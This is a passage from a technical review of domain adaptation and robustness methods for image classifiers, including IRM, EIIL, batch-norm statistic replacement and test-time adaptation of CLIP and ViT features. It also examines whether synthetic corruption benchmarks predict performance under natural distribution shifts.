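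It is also doubtful that CIP learned to ignore the bar. Adding the bar lowered target accuracy by 5.8 points for CIP and 5.9 points for the pooled baseline. The sources contained the information CIP needed, since the bar's link with the label reverses from one source to the next, but five sources may be too few for a network, as in the simulation above. JointDIP still seems to have benefited from CIP's features, so they may not need to be exactly invariant to be useful.

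Two simpler ways of combining CIP and DIP did not work as well. Training a network with CIP and then fine-tuning it with DIP gave 91.0% in variant III, the same as DIP alone. Adding the two penalties together gave 80.8%, worse than no adaptation.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on photographs of celebrities, with smiling as the label. They turned some photographs black and white, and selected images so that an open mouth was correlated with smiling in the last source but with not smiling in the target. When the correlation between colour and smiling also changed sign among the sources, JointDIP reached 87.3%, against 82.0% for DIP and 77.7% for the source-only baseline. When colour had a positive correlation with smiling in every environment, JointDIP reached 88.7%, slightly less than the 89.6% from pooling the sources.

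### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced Colored MNIST together with a method called invariant risk minimization (IRM), which uses no target images. IRM reverses the roles that features and labels have in CIP, and looks for features given which the distribution of the label is the same in every source. A single final classifier can then be optimal in every training environment. In practice, IRM trains a network f by minimizing

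Σ_e { R_e(f) + λ [dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1]² }

where R_e is the average loss in environment e and w is a number that multiplies the network's scores. The second term is positive if making the network more or less confident would reduce its loss in that environment.

In Colored MNIST, colour is 80% reliable in one training environment and 90% reliable in the other. A classifier that uses only colour will settle on a confidence of about 85%, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so it incurs a penalty. A classifier that uses only shape can avoid the penalty because shape is equally reliable in both.

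In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021), ordinary training got 13.8% of the test images right, and IRM got 65.5%. IRM's accuracy was still below the 73.0% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for a classifier given only grey images.

Creager and colleagues later noted that IRM's guarantee needs restrictive assumptions, such as linear data and many environments, and that on some nonlinear data its penalty has several optima, some of which are not invariant. They also cite a comparison across a suite of image classification tasks in which neither IRM nor similar methods consistently beat ordinary training when all methods were tuned with equal care.

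The white-bar digits fit this pattern. IRM reached 88.4% in variant III and 89.3% in variant IV, compared with 88.7% and 89.1% for the pooled baseline. A likely explanation is the lack of label noise. A network that fits the source labels almost perfectly has near-zero loss in every source, so its IRM penalty is also near zero, whether or not it uses the bar. The label noise in Colored MNIST prevents this.

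### Inferring the environments

IRM needs someone to divide the training data into environments. Creager and colleagues try to do this automatically with environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL). They first train an ordinary network as a reference model. Then they divide the training images into the two environments that maximize IRM's penalty on the reference model. Finally, they train a new network on these environments with IRM or another method that needs them.

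Making the reference model more confident reduces the loss on images it classifies correctly and increases the loss on those it gets wrong, so the penalty is largest when the two kinds are in separate environments. On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies on colour, so the ideal division puts images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then agrees with the label 100% of the time in one environment and never in the other, compared with 90% and 80% in the original environments. Shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both. This may be why EIIL reached 68.4%, slightly more than IRM did with the original environments.

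EIIL's weakness is that it needs a reference model that relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. Above 20% noise, EIIL did as well as IRM or better. Below 10%, shape predicted the training labels better than colour did, so the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed, although ordinary training did well. When they supplied a reference model that used only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level. The white-bar digits have no added label noise, so they resemble the setting where EIIL failed.

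On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues combined the inferred environments with group DRO, a method that minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. These were the accuracies on test images:

| Method | Average | Worst combination of bird and background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 60.3% |
| EIIL with group DRO | 96.9% | 78.7% |
| Group DRO with the true groups | 96.6% | 84.6% |

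EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap without labels for the backgrounds. It worked better here when the reference model was not fully trained, probably because networks learn easy features such as background colour early. It is hard to know when to stop training the reference model without validation images that reveal the problem. Creager and colleagues similarly describe their own results as optimistic because they reused settings that others had tuned with some validation data.

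### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining is a remedy that requires less computation. One trains a network as usual, freezes every layer except the last, and refits that layer on a smaller labelled set in which the label and the misleading feature are unrelated.

Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each equal to 1 for water and −1 for land. If its final layer computes bird + 2 × background, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Weights of 1 and 0 on the same features would classify every image correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues' 2022 results on Waterbirds suggest that this is often the problem, and that the features still contain the useful signal but the classifier weights it badly.

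If a good set of weights exists for the fixed features, adapting on those features is more promising than the drop in accuracy suggests. But last-layer retraining finds such weights by using labelled examples in which the correlation does not hold. DIP has only unlabelled target images, and in the three-feature example these led it to choose the worst possible feature.

New weights also can't make up for features that lack the necessary information or encode it in a form a linear classifier can't use, as in Eulig and colleagues' test of pretrained features.

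### Using a few images with a random alteration

Examples that break the correlation can also help a network learn better features. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) studies data in which one attribute, A, influences another, B, as when the label determines how likely an image is to have a white bar. Most of the training data are observational, so B depends on A. A small part is interventional, meaning someone set B at random.

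Their method, RepLIn, computes separate features for A and B and minimizes

L_pred + λ_dep L_dep + λ_self L_self

L_pred is the usual prediction loss for both attributes. L_dep measures the statistical dependence between the two sets of features, using only the interventional examples, because A and B are independent only in those examples. L_self decreases as each set of features becomes more dependent on its own attribute. Without it, the network could reduce L_dep by learning features unrelated to either attribute.

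Sreekumar and Boddeti tested RepLIn on artificial points in a plane. In the observational data, B always equals A, and B is easier to predict, so a network tends to use information about B to predict A. The table gives the accuracy for A when B is random. "Resampled" means that the interventional examples, however few, count as much in training as the observational ones.

| Method | 50% interventional | 5% | 1% |
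|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.9% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary training, resampled | 73.7% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| IRM | 78.2% | 76.3% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 80.1% | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| RepLIn | 87.9% | 73.6% | 67.5% |
| RepLIn, resampled | 88.5% | 86.4% | 78.4% |

With few interventional examples, RepLIn needs resampling to do well. At 1%, RepLIn without resampling was less accurate than ordinary training with it.

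Sreekumar and Boddeti also analyse a linear model with one measurement of A and one of B. Apart from useless features, there are two ways to make the features independent. Each attribute's features can use its own measurement, or the measurements can be swapped. L_dep is zero in both cases, much as DIP's penalty is zero for both the stroke and the bar. Here, however, the training labels can be used to detect the swap, because Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that the swapped solution has a higher training error if enough of the data are interventional. For the values in their simulation, a third of the data is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the results for 5% and 1% suggest that much less can be enough in practice.

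RepLIn also reportedly improves on ordinary training on celebrity photographs and online comments. With altered digits, interventional images are easy to make, since the experimenter can paint the bar at random on a small share of the training set. RepLIn also requires information about which images have the bar, which is easy to provide when the experimenter painted it and much harder when nobody knows what the misleading feature is.

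## Do large pretrained models and photographs behave in the same way?

Chen and Bühlmann's extractor was a small network trained only on clean digits. Other researchers have tried similar corrections on networks trained on a million to several billion photographs, and some of the same results hold. Correcting a simple shift in the features works when one alteration affects every image in much the same way and the class proportions stay the same, and it can do harm when these conditions fail. When the training set is very large, however, it is hard to know whether it already contained the alteration.

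### Replacing stored means and variances

Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, contain batch normalisation layers. For each channel, such a layer subtracts a mean μ from every value and divides the result by a standard deviation σ. After training, the network keeps using μ and σ from the training images, even if the target images have different values. The simplest remedy is to recompute μ and σ on unlabelled target images without changing the weights.

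Suppose an alteration changes every value z in a channel to az + b, where a is positive. The channel's mean becomes aμ + b and its standard deviation becomes aσ, so normalising with the new values gives

(az + b − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (z − μ) / σ

This output is exactly what the layer would have produced for the unaltered images. If a = 1, the alteration is a mean shift, so the method handles both mean shifts and changes of scale at every normalisation layer. Burns and Steinhardt (2021) point out in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* that a and b must be the same for every image and every position within a channel. Both must therefore be the same for every class too.

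Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested the remedy on ImageNet-C. They recomputed the statistics separately for each corruption and severity, using all 50,000 images. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, and all the families of networks among the 25 they tested improved. With few target images, they blended the new statistics with the stored ones:

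μ_new = (N μ_source + n μ_target) / (N + n)

n is the number of target images, and N sets how much weight the stored mean gets. The variances were blended in the same way. Eight images were enough to reach 48.6%. Even one image helped when N was 16, which leaves 16/17 of the weight on the stored values.

New means and variances restored much of ResNet-50's accuracy, so Schneider and colleagues conclude that the useful features are still present in the corrupted images. They also measured the distance between the stored and the new statistics, averaged over layers. Within a family of corruptions, such as blur, this distance predicted the error rate well. It still predicted errors after adaptation, so matching the means and variances probably left some of the shift in place.

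The remedy barely reduced the error when the corruptions and severities were shuffled together into one target, from 61.1% without adaptation to 60.9% with it. This target is a mixture of shifts, as described in the discussion of random alterations. Averaging over many corruptions gives values of a and b that suit none of them.

### When replacing the statistics does harm

Burns and Steinhardt looked for alterations that break the assumption. They used the same pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet and smaller networks for two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set made by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure, and Stylized ImageNet changes the texture and style of the photographs.

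| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 72.3% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 with a black border | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| TinyImageNet with a black border | 22.6% | 11.8% |

The black border is the most relevant case here because it is a mask. It covers the same region of every image, leaves the central quarter of the area visible and is unrelated to the label, but adaptation still made the networks much worse.

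To see why, suppose a channel has two positions. The value at the first averages 6 for class A and 2 for class B, with standard deviation 1, and the classifier chooses A when this value exceeds 4. The value at the second averages 4 for both classes. If the second position is blacked out, so that its value is always 0, the error stays at 2.3% because the classifier doesn't use that position. But the channel's average falls from 4 to 2, and adaptation maps the new average back to the old one. This raises the class B average at the first position from 2 to 4, so the classifier gets half of the class B images wrong. A method that compared averages position by position would have left the first position's average unchanged.

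Label shift causes the same failure here as it does with DIP. When Burns and Steinhardt adapted a network to corrupted CIFAR-10 images from a single class, its accuracy fell below 50%. Accuracy stayed high when they left the last 16 of the 37 normalisation layers unchanged, but leaving the first layers unchanged did not help. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, which are common to all classes, while late layers respond to the classes themselves. This is a problem for methods such as DIP, which people usually apply to last-layer features, where a change in class proportions is likely to have the largest effect.

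Adaptation lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images because of padding. Random crops add black padding to some training images, which affects the stored statistics. Test images have no padding, so adaptation adjusts for a harmless difference. Applying the training crops while recomputing the statistics brought accuracy back to 94.8%. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 to 63.8%, slightly above the unadapted network, but lowered it on ImageNet-C from 46.9% to 43.3%.

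Burns and Steinhardt argue that the method helps a lot with corruptions but little with ImageNet-V2 because it mainly undoes changes in local image statistics, such as texture, sharpness and contrast. Other researchers had used nearly the same operation to transfer the style of one picture to another. Newly collected photographs have much the same local statistics as the old ones, so the method has little to undo. Schneider and colleagues also found no gain on ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassifies them, the error stayed above 99%.

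### Gaussian alignment of CLIP features

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using only unlabelled test images. Vision transformers generally use layer normalisation, which has no stored values to replace, so recent adaptation methods often work on the features directly.

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a text description of each class. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*, add a model of how the image features are distributed. Their method, ADAPT, assumes that the features of each class k follow a normal distribution with its own mean μ_k and that all classes have the same covariance Σ. It also assumes that the classes are equally common. The best classifier is then linear, with the score

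μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − ½ μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_k

for class k. Without labels, the method has to estimate μ_k and Σ from CLIP's own guesses:

1. For each class, store the images that CLIP assigns to it with the most confidence, up to 16 when images arrive one at a time.
2. Set μ_k to 0.9 times the average of the stored features plus 0.1 times the features of the text description.
3. Estimate Σ from the stored images of all classes together.
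4. Classify each image by combining CLIP's original prediction, the score above and the image's similarity to the stored images.

This assumption is weaker than assuming a mean shift, because each class can move by a different vector. The three-pixel example shows how that can help. When pixel 2 turns white, the source classifier assigns about 98% of B images to A. The few images it still assigns to B are B images, with features just below 0, and the A images it is most confident about have features a little above 1. If each class has 1,000 images and the method stores 16 of each, the midpoint between the two stored averages is 0.5, which is the best threshold. Unlike a correction based on the overall average, this midpoint hardly moves if 90% of the images belong to A. This sketch leaves out steps 2 and 4 and works only because a few B images stay on the correct side. If the mask moved all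 of them across, the method would have no examples of B to start from.

Zhang and colleagues used the CLIP model ViT-B/16. On four sets of new images (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, sketches and artistic renditions), average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 65.4%. On ImageNet-C it rose only from 25.5% to 28.6%, or to 30.3% when the method could use the whole test set at once.

The gains on new images and on corruptions seem to have different sources. When the method stored confident images but did not update the means or the covariance, it averaged 64.9% on ImageNet and the four new sets, compared with 59.1% for plain CLIP and 66.5% for the full method. On corruptions, this version scored 25.1%, slightly below plain CLIP. So updating the Gaussian model accounts for the whole gain on corruptions but only a small part of the gain on new images. The wording of the class descriptions also matters. With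 CLIP's standard template instead of descriptions written by a language model, the full method scored 64.7% on ImageNet and the four new sets and 27.5% on corruptions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption on unaltered ImageNet photographs. They picked between two and ten feature dimensions at random and checked whether each class looked normally distributed. Over 92% of the tests found no significant departure from normality, but with about 50 images per class, such tests can miss moderate departures. Zhang and colleagues also found that over 99% of classes had a covariance close to the shared one. They did not check whether corrupted images keep these properties, which the method requires on ImageNet-C.

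### Searching for a correction in 16 directions

Another approach gives every image its own displacement but restricts its direction. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search*, compute the 16 directions in which the features of source images vary most. If V is the matrix of those directions and z is the feature vector of a test image, their method, ELaTTA, replaces z with

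z + Vp

where p contains 16 numbers. It tries 96 choices of p, in eight rounds of 12 that concentrate on the more promising ones, and keeps the one that makes the prediction most confident.

Suppose the alteration displaced the features by ξ, which has a part ξ₁ within the 16 directions and a part ξ₂ outside them. The squared distance from the corrected features to the original ones is then

‖ξ₁ + Vp‖² + ‖ξ₂‖²

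The search can remove the first term but not the second. The method therefore assumes that the important damage lies along the main directions of variation in the source. It also assumes that more confident predictions are more likely to be correct.

With ViT-Base, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy at the highest severity of ImageNet-C rose from 55.0% to 57.8%. Average accuracy across ImageNet-V2, artistic renditions and sketches rose from 60.0% to 63.7%. The choice of directions matters, since 16 random ones lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C to 49.2%.

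It is less clear that the method repairs a shift. Luo and colleagues also ran it on unaltered photographs, which have no shift to repair, and accuracy still rose from 85.2% to 87.1%. For ResNet-50, the gain was 6.0 points on unaltered photographs and only 2.8 on corrupted ones. Much of the benefit may come from settling close decisions between classes, whatever the environment. The result also depends on when the search stops. Two rounds changed almost nothing, and ten rounds gave lower accuracy than no adaptation. Luo and colleagues used eight because it scored best on ImageNet-C, but choosing the number this way requires labels.

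The method also cannot recover information that the features no longer contain. On photographs with reduced contrast, it improved ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.4 points at severity 1 and 3.1 points at severity 3. At severity 5, where the unadapted network classified 0.7% of images correctly, the method lowered accuracy by half a point.

### DINOv3 under corruption

*GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest of these backbones, a frozen DINOv3 transformer with about 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 billion images without labels. The experiments covered object detection and segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel), so the results do not translate directly into classification accuracy.

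Their method runs a few of the transformer's middle layers twice more and decides, patch by patch, how much of the resulting change to accept. If q_p is the feature vector of patch p, scaled to length 1, the similarity of patches p and r is the product q_p·q_r. The method measures how far the extra computation changes patch p's similarities to all N patches:

d_p = (1/N) Σ_r (new similarity − old similarity)²

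It then applies a fraction exp(−d_p / median d) of the change, so a patch with the median drift gets 37% of it. This assumes that the similarities from the ordinary pass remain reliable when the image is corrupted. That assumption has little to do with a mean shift. Adding the same vector to every patch generally changes the similarities, while rotating all the vectors together preserves them, even though that could ruin a linear classifier.

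Segmentation quality, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale of 0 to 100, rose only slightly, from 56.56 to 56.61 on corrupted photographs and from 62.55 to 62.72 on clean ones. The unmodified network's scores are more informative. Corruption lowered its score of 62.6 by about six points on average over five severities, but the drop varied greatly between corruptions. It was about one point each for changes of brightness, contrast and fog, ten for glass blur and twenty for zoom blur.

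| Method | Backbone | Assumption about the features | Corruptions | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Each class is Gaussian, with a shared covariance | 25.5 → 28.6 | 57.2 → 65.4 |
| ELaTTA | ViT-Base | The damage lies in 16 main source directions | 55.0 → 57.8 | 60.0 → 63.7 |
| GramLoop | DINOv3 ViT-7B/16 | Patch similarities survive the alteration | 54.9 → 55.0 | 66.3 → 66.5 |

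The first two rows give accuracy in percent, and the last gives a detection score. All three methods gained more on new images than on corruptions, whereas replacing normalisation statistics gained more on corruptions. A method's success on corruptions therefore depends on what it corrects and on how strong the corruption is. None of the three methods assumes that every image's features move by the same vector, so their results are not evidence for a mean shift in large models.

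### What pretraining repairs

More varied training can reduce error more than adaptation does. Schneider and colleagues compared versions of ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, before and after adapting them by replacing the normalisation statistics. The numbers are errors on ImageNet-C relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

| Training | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.7 |
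| 3.5 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| The same, with a larger network | 45.7 | 47.3 |

The network pretrained on Instagram images did better without adaptation than the ImageNet network did with it. Adaptation did not improve the Instagram network, and it made the larger network slightly worse. Apparently the corruptions no longer changed the means and variances in a way worth correcting.

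A classifier may fail on a target because it extrapolates poorly to images unlike any in the source, or because the source data are biased, meaning that they contain a spurious correlation. Masked digits test the first kind of failure, and digits with a white bar linked to the label mainly test the second. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024), Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry proposed the rule of thumb that pretraining can help with poor extrapolation but not with bias. Pretraining can supply features that still work on unfamiliar images, but if colour predicts the source labels, training the classifier on those labels still rewards the use of colour.

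Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, provide a large body of evidence on the same question. They trained over 100,000 models, covering 26 methods and 168 pairs of source and target. For most pairs, they took images with several labelled properties and selected the source images to create one or more of three shifts:

- **Spurious correlation:** a property such as colour agrees with the label in all but 1% of source images.
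- **Low data drift:** some values of a property are rare in the source.
- **Unseen data shift:** some values are missing from the source, for example when there are no blue objects.

In the target, all values are equally common and independent of the label. The table gives average accuracy over these constructed pairs and over three datasets with natural shifts (wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides), with and without ImageNet pretraining.

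| Method | Constructed, from scratch | Constructed, pretrained | Natural, from scratch | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ResNet-18) | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Random augmentation | 71.5% | 85.3% | 51.9% | 68.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

On the constructed pairs, pretraining improved the results of ordinary training by 19 points. Random augmentation, which makes simple changes to training images, such as altering their colours, improved them by 9 points, and group DRO improved them by only 1.

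These averages mix all the shifts, but Jeon and colleagues also compared the kinds of shift. Spurious correlation was the hardest, and adding another shift to it made almost no difference. When there was no spurious correlation, most pretrained methods beat CLIP and the other general-purpose models, which classified the images without training on the source data. Most did worse than those models when there was a spurious correlation, because the general-purpose models had never trained on the biased labels.

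These results partly agree with the rule of thumb. Spurious correlation remained the main difficulty after pretraining, but pretraining improved accuracy under every kind of shift. The improvement under spurious correlation may be due to the 1% of counterexamples, because good features make it easier to learn from a few of them. Without counterexamples, the labels don't determine whether shape or colour is the right feature, and pretraining can only make one of them easier to use.

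General-purpose models did not work well on every dataset either. The larger of two CLIP models reached 91% on simple coloured shapes and 98% on celebrity photographs, but only 14% on the wildlife photographs and 50% on the tissue slides, which have only two classes. All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier.

### Has the network already met the alteration?

The Instagram-trained networks may have resisted corruption because they learned features that cope with unfamiliar changes, or because their training images already included blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. The figures above cannot separate these two explanations. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to keep such corruptions out of training, but nobody can enforce that when the training set is billions of images from the web.

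The same doubt applies to new images. ViT-Base got 85% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right but only 59% of artistic renditions. CLIP did better on renditions (74%) than on ordinary photographs (67%). The renditions cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which makes them easier in one respect for both networks. Part of the difference may be that CLIP's captioned training images include many drawings and paintings, so renditions would hardly be a shift for it.

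Augmentation can have the same effect with a much smaller training set. If the source contains no blue objects, randomly changing colours during training may supply some. Jeon and colleagues explain the success of augmentation in essentially this way, saying that a wider range of training inputs makes the network more likely to recognise new ones. Even the black-border test was not completely new to the networks, because their padded training crops had narrow black edges.

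A small shift in a network's features is hard to interpret if the network may have seen similar alterations in training. Suppose a white mask moves the features of one network a tenth as much as those of another. The first network's architecture may limit the effect of local changes, or its developers may have trained it on images with random patches removed. Only the first explanation gives a reason to expect the same stability under a different alteration. Such training also affects comparisons between adaptation methods. If a network has already learned to ignore the mask, DIP can improve results very little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that matching features does not work.

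The clearest test is to train two copies of the same network, one with the alteration in its training images and one without, and compare how far the alteration moves their features. Jain and colleagues came close to this when they retrained ResNet-50 on partly blacked-out images, though they compared predictions rather than features. This test usually takes too much compute for a network with billions of training images. An alternative that takes less is to compare an alteration that is unlikely to occur on the web, such as an arbitrary pattern of coloured blocks, with a common one that does similar damage to a network trained from scratch on clean images. If the large network's features stay stable only under the common alteration, exposure to it during training is the more likely explanation. Prior exposure is not in doubt for Chen and Bühlmann's small network, because they chose its training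 images themselves.

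## Do results on altered pixels predict behaviour under natural shifts?

Results on altered images might predict how well a trained model will perform under a natural shift, such as a change of hospital or season. They might also predict which training or adaptation method will do best. A benchmark could be off by 20 points on every accuracy and still rank the methods correctly. It could also predict the accuracy of ordinary models well but overrate a method that happens to suit its alterations.

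### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. They call a shift natural if all the images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone has modified existing images to test robustness. Their natural shifts include frames from videos, a collection of objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-V2.

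A more accurate model usually does better on every test set, so raw accuracy can't show whether resistance to corruption carries over. Taori and colleagues therefore took 78 models trained without any special measures for robustness and fitted a line (on a logit scale) that predicts accuracy under a shift from accuracy on ordinary test images. If β is this prediction, the effective robustness of a model f is

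ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts 70% for A and 82% for B, then A has an effective robustness of 5 points and B has one of −6 points, even though B is more accurate on the shifted images.

On ImageNet-V2, the line accounted for almost all the differences between the ordinary models (r² = 1.00 after rounding). Among the other models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to cause errors. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a much better guide to accuracy on new photographs than resistance to corruption is.

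Robustness to some individual alterations, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, correlated more strongly with robustness to newly collected datasets than average robustness across alterations did. But training on brightness changes or blur did not make models substantially more robust to those datasets, so the relationship is probably not causal.

Only larger and more varied training sets helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

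### Raw scores on real bad weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They took segmentation networks trained on street scenes and compared their scores on synthetic corruptions, at the middle severity, with their scores on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

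| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name does not reliably indicate what it predicts. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

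These correlations use raw scores, which can agree simply because models that score higher on clean images also tend to score higher under both corruption and bad weather. Suppose models' scores on clean images have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that corruption and bad weather each change a model's score by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. The two raw scores then have a correlation of 25/29, or 0.86, even though resistance to corruption is unrelated to resistance to weather. The results of Taori and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Agnihotri and colleagues, which support using corruptions to choose among existing segmentation networks. Scores on clean images might work just as well for this.

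### Alterations that resemble the training images

A possible explanation for the mixed evidence comes from Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They describe an alteration t by the average displacement it causes in a network's last-layer features:

f(t) = E[φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

Mintun and colleagues used the shared displacement (the average defined earlier) to measure how closely the augmented images in a training set resemble a given corruption. They sampled 100,000 augmentations and took the distance from the corruption's shared displacement to that of the nearest augmentation. Across 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations, this distance predicted CIFAR-10 error well for most corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because its effect varies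 a lot from image to image, which an average can't capture.

They used the nearest sample because a network seems to need only a few similar training images to do well on a corruption. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. If the same holds for networks trained on web images, even a small proportion of blurred photographs could keep their error on blur low.

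Mintun and colleagues then built a second set of ImageNet corruptions. They chose ten whose average displacements were far from those of ImageNet-C, and matched the overall difficulty for a normally trained ResNet-50. The table gives error rates:

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of simple changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
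| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (blends of several simple changes) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 points on ImageNet-C to 1.1 on the new corruptions. It was almost level with AugMix on ImageNet-C but fell behind AutoAugment on the new corruptions. Changing the corruptions can therefore change how methods rank, even when both test sets are synthetic. Networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation did not consistently do worse on the new corruptions, which suggests that these are not simply harder.

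Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness also carries over to natural shifts, but only those that resemble the synthetic ones. They did not test this directly, but it fits one of Taori and colleagues' results. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on artistic renditions, while augmentation did little for most other natural shifts.

### Newer models and physical recaptures

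Corruptions may be more useful for predicting which images will cause errors than which models will make them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested this with 44 classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Other researchers had already rephotographed these images from a screen under 54 conditions and from paper prints under 162. Wei and colleagues applied nine corruptions at two severities to the originals. For each image that a model classified correctly when clean, they averaged the probability the model gave to the true class across the corrupted versions. They treated images with a low average as risky.

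The table shows the share of failures under mild recapture conditions that a tester would find by checking only the riskiest 20% of images. Checking a random 20% of images would find about 20% of the failures.

| Basis for ranking images | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |
| Average over natural transformations | 60% | 37% |
| Average over corruptions | 67% | 45% |

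The corruptions added 9 points to what clean confidence predicted alone. When Wei and colleagues swapped the scores between images of the same class, the predictions got worse, so the scores contain information about individual images as well as classes. But a recaptured photograph shows the same object in the same scene, and recapture mainly changes light, colour and sharpness, much as corruptions do. Recapture is therefore a favourable case for transfer, and the result does not show that corruptions would predict failures on new scenes.

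For models trained on images with captions, the ranking depends on the test. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares CLIP with two similar models, SigLIP and ALIGN, on corrupted images from six fields, and reports that CLIP had the lowest corruption error in every field. But SigLIP's performance fell less than CLIP's relative to clean images in medical diagnosis and manufacturing. ALIGN's accuracy was high on clean images but dropped sharply under mild noise.

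*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that SigLIP2, a later version of SigLIP, did best in nearly every test on difficult natural images. A version of CLIP designed for robustness classified only 34.2% of ImageNet-A correctly. That figure should be read with care, because ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that, for models better than ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. Even when photographs are unmodified, much of a test set's difficulty can come from how they were selected.

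### The ranking of methods across datasets

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) is probably the broadest comparison of methods. It covers more than 85,000 models trained with 19 methods, including augmentation, pretraining, IRM and replacing normalisation statistics. Four of its six datasets show simple objects with controlled properties, and the other two contain tissue slides and wildlife photographs. It uses the three shifts described earlier in connection with pretraining: spurious correlation, low data drift and unseen data shift.

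Their framework assumes that an image depends on a set of attributes, such as shape, colour or hospital. If y¹, …, yᴷ are the attributes and x is the image, then

p(y¹, …, yᴷ, x) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ)

Only the first factor changes between source and target. For an unseen data shift, Wiles and colleagues also require at least two values of the changing attribute in the training data, so that a model has some chance to learn to ignore that attribute. Chen and Bühlmann's test with eleven source masks meets this requirement, but their test with one does not.

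Wiles and colleagues found that no method was best across all datasets and shifts, and they found no easy way to tell in advance which would work best. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent gains came from using a generative network to make new training images with different attribute values. Under low data drift, they came from pretraining on ImageNet. Pretraining and augmentation often helped across the datasets and shifts, while methods for learning invariant features helped on some of them.

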